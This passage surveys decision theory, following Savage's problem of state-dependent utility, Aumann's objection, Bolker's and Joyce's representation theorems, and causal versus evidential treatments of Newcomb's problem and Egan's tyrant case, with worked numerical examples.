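where p and q are any two probability functions that give every state a positive probability. Take an agent with two states, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and a utility function u. Replace the probabilities with 0.8 and 0.2, and the utilities with 0.625u in the first state and 2.5u in the second. Since 0.8 × 0.625 and 0.2 × 2.5 both equal 0.5, every act has the same expected utility as before. The preferences are identical, so if they satisfied Savage's axioms under the old description they satisfy them under the new one.

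Savage proved that only one probability function fits the agent's preferences if her utilities are state-independent. Baccelli quotes Karni, who describes that condition as a convention that the axioms do not imply. Without it, we could assign all of Savage's agents the same uniform probabilities and attribute their differences in behaviour to their utilities. Utility is affected less, because changing the probabilities and utilities in this way preserves the ranking of consequences and the comparison of differences between them in every state with a positive probability. An agent's choices therefore still reveal a good deal about what she wants.

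It can even be unclear which prizes have a constant value. Baccelli gives a short version of an example by Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, with two currencies whose exchange rate is uncertain. Suppose that tomorrow a pound will be worth either $1 or $2, and that a trader is indifferent between getting $100 if it is worth $1 and getting $100 if it is worth $2. If we treat dollars as having a constant value, each exchange rate has a probability of 1/2. She must also be indifferent between getting £200 if the pound is worth $1 and £100 if it is worth $2, since both amount to $200. If we instead treat pounds as constant and assume that twice the money is worth twice as much to her, the same preferences give the $1 rate a probability of 1/3 and the $2 rate 2/3. Both descriptions satisfy P3 and P4. Savage had come across a case in which seemingly equivalent descriptions gave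 different probabilities, and he blamed the way he had constructed the small world.

We could ask the trader which currency she thinks in, or what she plans to buy, but her answers would not be choices among acts. Drèze thought choices could separate beliefs from utilities only when the agent has some influence over the states, which Savage's theory excludes. Baccelli accepts that such influence can be enough but argues that it is not necessary.

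Joyce concludes only that Savage's unique probabilities are no reason to prefer Savage's theory. These arguments do not show that Jeffrey's theory is better at measuring beliefs, because in most cases it doesn't determine unique probabilities either.

### Defending constant acts

In January 1971 the game theorist Robert Aumann put the problem to Savage in a letter, which Karni summarises. A man's wife is ill and needs an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may well bet on her survival, because if she dies the money will be "somehow worthless" to him. Savage's definition would then overstate his confidence that she will survive. Aumann concluded that in such a case nothing qualifies as a consequence in Savage's sense, because nothing has a value independent of whether she lives.

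Savage admitted that the difficulty was serious. He replied that his theory was a framework into which he hoped to fit many decisions, and that he could accept some departure from common sense to do so. He could say, for instance, that he would not mind being hanged if it did no harm to his health or reputation. He could also contemplate that the wife "dies medically and yet is restored in good health to her husband".

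If the husband can do this, $100 with his wife alive is a consequence he can value in every state, and the observer can use it to find out what he believes. Savage's reply thus deals with the kind of state-dependence Aumann described, but it does not answer Joyce's complaint about implausible prospects, since Savage concedes that they are odd and asks us to put up with them. Karni finds it far-fetched that people engage in such exercises when they make decisions. Gaifman and Liu add that the agent must not only imagine a miracle but also take it seriously enough to give it a utility alongside ordinary outcomes.

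Karni offers a more sensible reading of Savage's words. He thinks Savage and Aumann were wrong to treat "the wife dies" as a state, because it is also a consequence. His states specify what would happen with the operation and what would happen without it, and in one of them she dies either way. A constant act that saves her is then a treatment that does not yet exist, and it is not absurd to suppose that it would work where both available options fail. The driver can likewise imagine leaving her car in a locked garage. This would keep the windscreen intact even in the state "smashed either way", because that state specifies only what would happen if she left the car on the street and paid or refused.

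The husband can now imagine that his wife receives the new treatment while he bets on whether the operation would have succeeded. She lives either way, so the $100 is worth the same to him whether he wins it on the operation or on the coin, and if he thinks the operation had an even chance of success, he will be indifferent between the two bets. Karni acknowledges that if the new treatment replaces the operation, nobody can settle the bet, and an observer can only ask the husband what he would choose. This is a problem for economists who want to infer beliefs from observed choices, but it should trouble Joyce less, since he rejects the behaviourism behind that demand.

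Karni therefore answers the objection that constant acts are incoherent, at least where we can imagine a suitable treatment or garage. He only partly answers Joyce's complaint about the richness of the prospects, because Savage's proof needs such a device for every consequence. He does not solve the small-worlds problem either, since the value of "the wife lives" may depend on things his states omit, such as how well she recovers.

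Gaifman and Liu show that Savage's theory can do without most constant acts. They need only two: a better one, c1, with utility 1, and a worse one, c0, with utility 0. Bets that pay c1 if an event happens and c0 if it doesn't are enough to determine all the probabilities. To find the utility of any other consequence, they use an act that yields it only in states where it can occur, so the agent never has to imagine it in a state that rules it out. Suppose a cook thinks the sixth egg is good with probability 0.8. He is indifferent between an act that yields a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and c0 if it is rotten, and a gamble that yields c1 with probability 0.6 and c0 otherwise. Then 0.8 times the utility of the omelette equals 0.6, so its utility is 0.75.

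The proof covers acts with finitely many possible consequences. Savage wanted to cover acts with infinitely many as well. He recognized the argument that finitely many are enough, since even the length of a human life, rounded to the nearest second, has only finitely many values, but he replied that the same argument would remove infinite sets from all of applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu think finite acts are enough for a theory of how people should decide, and they seem right. They also refuse to replace the omelette with an equivalent sum of money, because much of the appeal of Savage's theory is that it can evaluate things other than money.

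Their result removes most of the prospects Joyce objected to. It also eases the choice between coarse and fine consequences, since the holidaymaker can now assign a utility to "a boat trip in the sun" without imagining one in the rain. But she still has to include the weather in her table, so Savage's formula remains unreliable for small worlds. Each of the two remaining constant acts must also have the same value in every state, even in a nuclear war. The trader's probabilities depend on which constant acts are used. If c0 is nothing and c1 is $100, her probability that the pound will be worth $1 is 1/2, but if c1 is £100, it is 1/3.

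## Jeffrey's framework with causal supposition: what Joyce builds and what it costs

Gaifman and Liu reduce the number of constant acts Savage needs to two, but Jeffrey's theory needs none. It treats acts, states and consequences all as propositions, which the agent ranks by their desirability as news. "I pay the man", "my windscreen is intact" and "I pay the man and my windscreen is intact" all belong to one ranking. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true at will. What counts as a state depends on who is deciding. Bradley (2015), in *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, points out that rain is a state for a farmer but a consequence for a shaman who performs rain dances.

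### Bolker's theorem

Bolker showed when a ranking of this kind fits Jeffrey's formula for desirability. His central axiom, averaging, requires that if X and Y cannot both be true and the agent prefers X to Y, she ranks "X or Y" between them. In an example from *Subjective naturalism in decision theory*, someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum should rank "I visit one or the other" below the first and above the second.

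Where the value of "X or Y" falls between the values of X and Y depends on how probable each is, so preferences can reveal beliefs without any bets. Suppose a job applicant will get at most one offer. She values an offer from firm A or firm B at 10 and an offer from firm C at 0. If she would rather learn that the offer came from "A or C" than from "B or C", she must think A more likely than B to hire her. With probabilities of 0.3 for A and 0.1 each for B and C, the first news is worth 0.3 × 10 / 0.4 = 7.5 and the second 0.1 × 10 / 0.2 = 5. Another axiom, impartiality, requires that if A and B come out equally probable in one comparison of this kind, they come out equally probable in all of them.

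The remaining axioms are structural. One requires that the agent can divide any proposition into more specific ones without end. No real person has preferences that rich, but Joyce thinks we can read these axioms as requiring only that her ranking can be extended to a richer one that satisfies them. She never has to rank a boat trip in the sun on a rainy day, because the ranking excludes contradictions.

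Bradley, a former student of Jeffrey's who reviewed Joyce's book in 2001, prefers this framework because two of Savage's requirements are hard to satisfy together. An act and a state must determine the consequence, which is easiest if we describe consequences coarsely. Each consequence must also have the same value in every state, which requires a fine description. In Bradley's example, someone is deciding whether to buy health insurance. Money may be worth more or less to her when she is ill, and she may take less care of her health once insured. Unlike Jeffrey's formula, Savage's would require her to list everything that links her health to the value of money, such as how much help her friends would give, and everything that links the insurance to her health.

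### Newcomb's problem

Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it uses no causal notions. Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, suggests that it needs some. A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. He is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

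| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, Jeffrey's formula gives

V(one box) = 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

V(both) = 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000

It favours one box for any predictor who is right more than 50.05% of the time. But her choice cannot change what is in the opaque box, and she will get $1,000 more by taking both boxes, whatever the opaque one contains. Dominance reasoning failed for the driver because her choice affected the windscreen, but it seems sound here. Taking one box is good news about the prediction, just as declining the third cocktail was good news about the drinker's genes.

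According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most common objection to causal decision theory is that taking one box is correct because people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply that the predictor rewards irrationality, and that someone who takes one box and finds a million would have had $1,001,000 if she had taken both. They can also accept that, before the prediction, it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box. Not everyone is persuaded, and a reader who would still take one box has little reason to go beyond Jeffrey's original theory. Joyce goes further because he thinks a theory of choice should not recommend an act that leaves the agent worse off in every state than another available act would.

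### Learning and supposing

Joyce argues that Jeffrey was right about what it is to value something but wrong about the standpoint from which an agent should judge her acts. Jeffrey has her imagine learning that she performs an act, but Joyce thinks she should use causal supposition and ask what would happen if she performed it.

Joyce writes P(X ‖ C) for the probability of X on the supposition that C is true, and sets three conditions:

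1. For any given C, these probabilities obey the usual laws of probability.
2. P(C ‖ C) = 1.
3. P(X ‖ C) ≥ P(X & C).

By the third condition, supposing C can raise the probability of a possibility in which C is true, but can never lower it.

Ordinary conditional probability meets all three conditions. So does imaging, a procedure Joyce takes from Lewis and uses for causal supposition. To image on an act, the agent moves the probability of each possibility in which she does not perform it to what would have happened if she had. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem thinks she is equally likely to take one box or both.

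| | Full, takes one | Full, takes both | Empty, takes one | Empty, takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her probabilities now | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| If she learns that she takes one | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| If she causally supposes that she takes one | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

Learning that she takes one box eliminates the second and fourth possibilities and scales up the other two, keeping their ratio at 99 to 1. Under causal supposition, the 0.495 for "empty, takes both" moves to "empty, takes one", because leaving the $1,000 behind would not have filled the opaque box.

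Joyce's value for an act is then

V(A ‖ A) = Σ P(S ‖ A) · V(S ‖ A), summed over all the states S,

where V(S ‖ A) is the desirability of S on the supposition that she performs A. This is Jeffrey's formula with suppositional probabilities in place of ordinary ones, so it keeps his partition invariance. If the supposition is causal, taking one box is worth 500,000 and taking both is worth 501,000. If it is ordinary conditional probability, V(A ‖ A) is just Jeffrey's V(A), and the values are 990,000 and 11,000 again. A driver who believes the man is running a protection racket gets 0.05 and 0.9 for "smashed" with either kind of supposition, and pays.

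### What would have happened otherwise

Imaging depends on what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, and causal theorists disagree about how much of this is settled. *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory* ranks their theories by how much each assumes.

Gibbard and Harper assume the most, because they weight each outcome by the probability that it would result if the agent performed the act. This works only if there is always a fact about which outcome that would be. Suppose a bet on a coin toss costs $100 and pays $1 if the coin lands heads. If you don't toss the coin, there may be no fact about how it would have landed. "If I took the bet, I would lose $99" and "If I took the bet, I would lose $100" then both have probability 0, and the formula gives the bet a value of 0, the same as declining it, even though the bet loses money either way.

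Lewis needs only a fact about the chances. His formula, which Joyce also uses in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory* (2009), is

U(A) = Σ P(K) · u(A, K), summed over all the dependency hypotheses K.

A dependency hypothesis specifies as fully as possible how the things the agent cares about depend on what she does. One such hypothesis about the coin is that heads would have a chance of 0.5 if you took the bet, which makes the bet worth −99.5. In Newcomb's problem, the two relevant hypotheses are that the opaque box is full whatever the agent does and that it is empty whatever she does. Jeffrey would weight each hypothesis K by its probability given the act, P(K | A), whereas Lewis uses its unconditional probability, P(K), because the agent's choice doesn't affect which hypothesis is true.

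Lewis's formula and Joyce's agree when the chances are settled. To find P(S ‖ A), the driver works out how probable S would be under each hypothesis K if she performed A, then averages the results, weighted by P(K). But Joyce allows that even the chances may be unsettled, in which case his theory only sets limits on P(S ‖ A). Suppose the driver gives a probability of 0.8 to the hypothesis that "smashed" would have a chance of 0.9 if she refused, and 0.2 to the hypothesis that there is no fact about what the chance would be. Her P(smashed ‖ refuse) must then be at least 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and at most 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.92. Joyce's theory therefore applies to more cases than Lewis's, but it gives her less guidance in the additional cases.

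### Probabilities that preferences leave open

Before Joyce could prove a representation theorem for this theory, he had to deal with a weakness in Bolker's. Bolker's axioms usually leave the agent's probabilities open. Scale V so that a proposition certain to be true has a desirability of 0. Then take any P and V that fit her preferences, and any number c that keeps 1 + cV(X) safely above 0 for every proposition X. Bolker's equations define another pair that fits equally well:

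P′(X) = P(X) · [1 + cV(X)]

V′(X) = V(X) · (1 + c) / [1 + cV(X)]

Suppose X and not-X each have a probability of 0.5, with desirabilities of 1 and −1. If c is 0.5, the probabilities become 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the desirabilities become 1 × 1.5 / 1.5 = 1 and −1 × 1.5 / 0.5 = −3. Her preferences stay the same, because V′ ranks propositions in the same order as V. So we cannot tell from her preferences whether she thinks X and not-X are equally likely, or thinks not-X is less likely but much worse. If all her original desirabilities lie between −1 and 1, c can be any number between −1 and 1, so the probability of X can be anything between 0 and 1.

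The probabilities are unique only if there is no limit to how good or bad things can be. Joyce thinks rational preferences must have such a limit, because without one we get paradoxes such as the St Petersburg game, a gamble with infinite expected utility.

This undermines one of Savage's aims, to derive the laws of probability from rational preference. Joyce proves that someone whose preferences have limits can obey all of Bolker's axioms and still hold beliefs that no probability function fits. She might be more confident in X than in Y, and also in not-X than in not-Y. If her preferences do not settle how likely X is compared with Y, they cannot show that she has made a mistake.

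Joyce solves this by laying down axioms for the agent's confidence as well as her preferences. He takes most of the confidence axioms from de Finetti. One is that if Z is incompatible with both X and Y, she is more confident in X than in Y just when she is more confident in "X or Z" than in "Y or Z". Together with a continuity axiom and conditions that make her beliefs fit her preferences, these axioms leave only one probability function. In the example above, if her confidence in X corresponds to a probability of 0.75, then c must be (0.75 − 0.5) / (0.5 × 1) = 0.5, and the desirabilities must be 1 and −3.

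The drawback is that Joyce assumes what Savage hoped to prove. He accepts this because he thinks it was a mistake to expect preferences to determine beliefs. He points out that a Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely. Economists who can observe only choices may miss Savage's method more than Joyce does, although it gave unique probabilities only by treating utilities as state-independent.

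The method was also incomplete. Elliott (2017) points out in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction* that Savage's model gives acts no probabilities, so his theorem cannot show that a rational agent's beliefs about her acts and their consequences obey the laws of probability. Elliott doubts that Jeffrey's theorem is much better for this purpose.

Bradley had tried another solution in 1999, adding conditional propositions to Jeffrey's theory. Joyce objects that this requires, for any X and Y, some Z such that the agent is indifferent between X and "Y and Z". If X is a quiet weekend and Y is a nuclear war, it is hard to see what Z could be.

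### One theorem for both schools

Causal decision theory had a representation theorem before Joyce's. In *A Foundation for Causal Decision Theory*, Armendt (1986) adapted a theorem by Peter Fishburn to Skyrms's version of the theory and obtained a unique probability function. But Joyce says that Fishburn's theory, like Savage's, achieves uniqueness only by assuming an implausibly rich set of prospects.

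Joyce's theorem, in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, the seventh chapter of his book, builds on Bolker's. Joyce treats each supposition as a standpoint from which the agent has a full set of beliefs and preferences. On the supposition that she pays, the driver ranks propositions by how much she would welcome them and, separately, by how confident she is in them. She does the same on the supposition that she refuses. Within each supposition, her preferences must obey Bolker's axioms, her confidence must obey de Finetti's, and the two rankings must be consistent with each other. These conditions yield a probability function and a desirability function for each supposition, related by Jeffrey's formula.

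To choose between paying and refusing, she must also compare prospects across suppositions, because the value of each act is its desirability on the supposition that she performs it. The comparison makes sense because a supposition changes only how probable things are. A complete description of how everything turns out has the same desirability under every supposition.

The framework so far leaves open whether the suppositions are causal. To get evidential decision theory, we add the requirement that supposing an act preserves the relative probabilities of the possibilities in which the agent performs it, as learning did in the Newcomb table. Only ordinary conditional probability meets this requirement. To get causal decision theory, we instead interpret the suppositions causally. The theorem therefore gives causal decision theory the kind of foundation that evidential decision theory already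 had, but it cannot settle which theory is right.

### Can an agent predict her own choice?

Joyce's third condition refers to P(X & C), so if C is an act, the agent needs a probability for performing it. Spohn and Isaac Levi deny that she can have one while she is still deciding. Philosophers call this the thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction. According to Elliott, some who accept it count the absence of probabilities for acts as an advantage of Savage's theory.

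They have some reason to worry. The causal probability that the opaque box is full was 0.5 only because the agent thought she was equally likely to take one box or both. If she were 90% sure that she would take both, that probability would be 0.108. Her decision would be the same, since taking both would be worth 109,000 and taking one 108,000, still a difference of 1,000.

In his 2009 talk, Joyce accepts that probabilities for acts are usually irrelevant in this way, but argues that they sometimes matter. He discusses a case from the philosopher Andy Egan in which you can shoot at a tyrant. Killing him is worth 10, missing is worth −10, and not shooting is worth 0. Some people have a brain lesion that makes them more likely to shoot and also makes them miss. You initially think there is a 0.3 chance that you have it, so shooting is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. But 75% of the people who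 shoot have the lesion, so you have more reason to think you would miss as you become more inclined to shoot.

Egan thinks causal decision theory wrongly tells you to shoot. Joyce replies that you should not act on the figure of 4 until you have used all your evidence about what shooting would cause. That evidence includes your inclination to shoot. As the inclination grows, your probability for the lesion rises and the value of shooting falls. On the account of this process Joyce finds more plausible, you end up with a probability of 0.4 for shooting and 0.5 for the lesion. Both options are then worth 0, and you may choose either. He admits he has no principled argument against another account, on which the probability of shooting ends up at 0.6.

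According to Joyce, while you deliberate, these probabilities are predictions of what you will do. Once you have considered everything, they measure how strongly you are motivated towards each act. This may not satisfy Levi, but anyone who rejects probabilities for acts needs another way for you to take account of your inclination to shoot.

Other writers see such probabilities as a strength. *Subjective naturalism* favors Jeffrey's framework over Savage's partly because Jeffrey's allows an agent to have beliefs about her own choices. London and Mohseni (2025) adopt Jeffrey's framework in *Learning the Value of Value Learning* to study when people should stop to clarify their values. They do so because they need probabilities for the more specific acts that an option such as "divide the orange" may turn out to include.

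### Is causal supposition better than choosing the right states?

Jeffrey tried several times to analyse causal beliefs in terms of ordinary conditional probabilities. Joyce thinks this is impossible, though he gives no argument. He takes causal supposition as primitive.

His three conditions leave the agent much freedom. For a driver who thinks she is as likely to pay as to refuse, with the same conditional probabilities as before, they require only that P(smashed ‖ pay) be between 0.025 and 0.525, and P(smashed ‖ refuse) between 0.45 and 0.95. If she blames the man, she will use 0.05 and 0.9, and pay. If she thinks her choice is only a sign of how rough the street is, she will use 0.475 for both, and refuse. Both pairs satisfy the conditions, so her causal beliefs have to determine which pair she uses.

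She needed the same beliefs to assign probabilities to Savage's redrawn states. Armendt had faced a similar problem in his dissertation, *Rational Decision Theory* (1983), since Skyrms's theory seems to require an agent to know which states are causally independent before she can apply it. He answered that her conditional preferences can identify these states. Joyce doesn't need them, because his formula works with any partition.

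The difference shows in Newcomb's problem if the agent uses the states "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong". These have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 whichever option she takes, so they are evidentially independent of her choice. Savage's formula gives 990,000 for one box and 11,000 for both, so it ranks one box higher. But the states are not causally independent of her choice, because if the predictor expected her to take one box, she can make him wrong by taking both. Under causal supposition, "right" has a probability of 0.5 with either option, and Joyce's formula gives 500,000 for one box and 501,000 for both, as before.

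So causal supposition lets the agent apply her causal judgement to whatever states she started with, though it does not reduce how much of that judgement she needs. It also fits a representation theorem that does not require the incoherent acts that came with the redrawn states. Bradley adds conditional propositions to Jeffrey's framework so that it can represent Savage's acts as well, and then derives Savage's theory as a special case.
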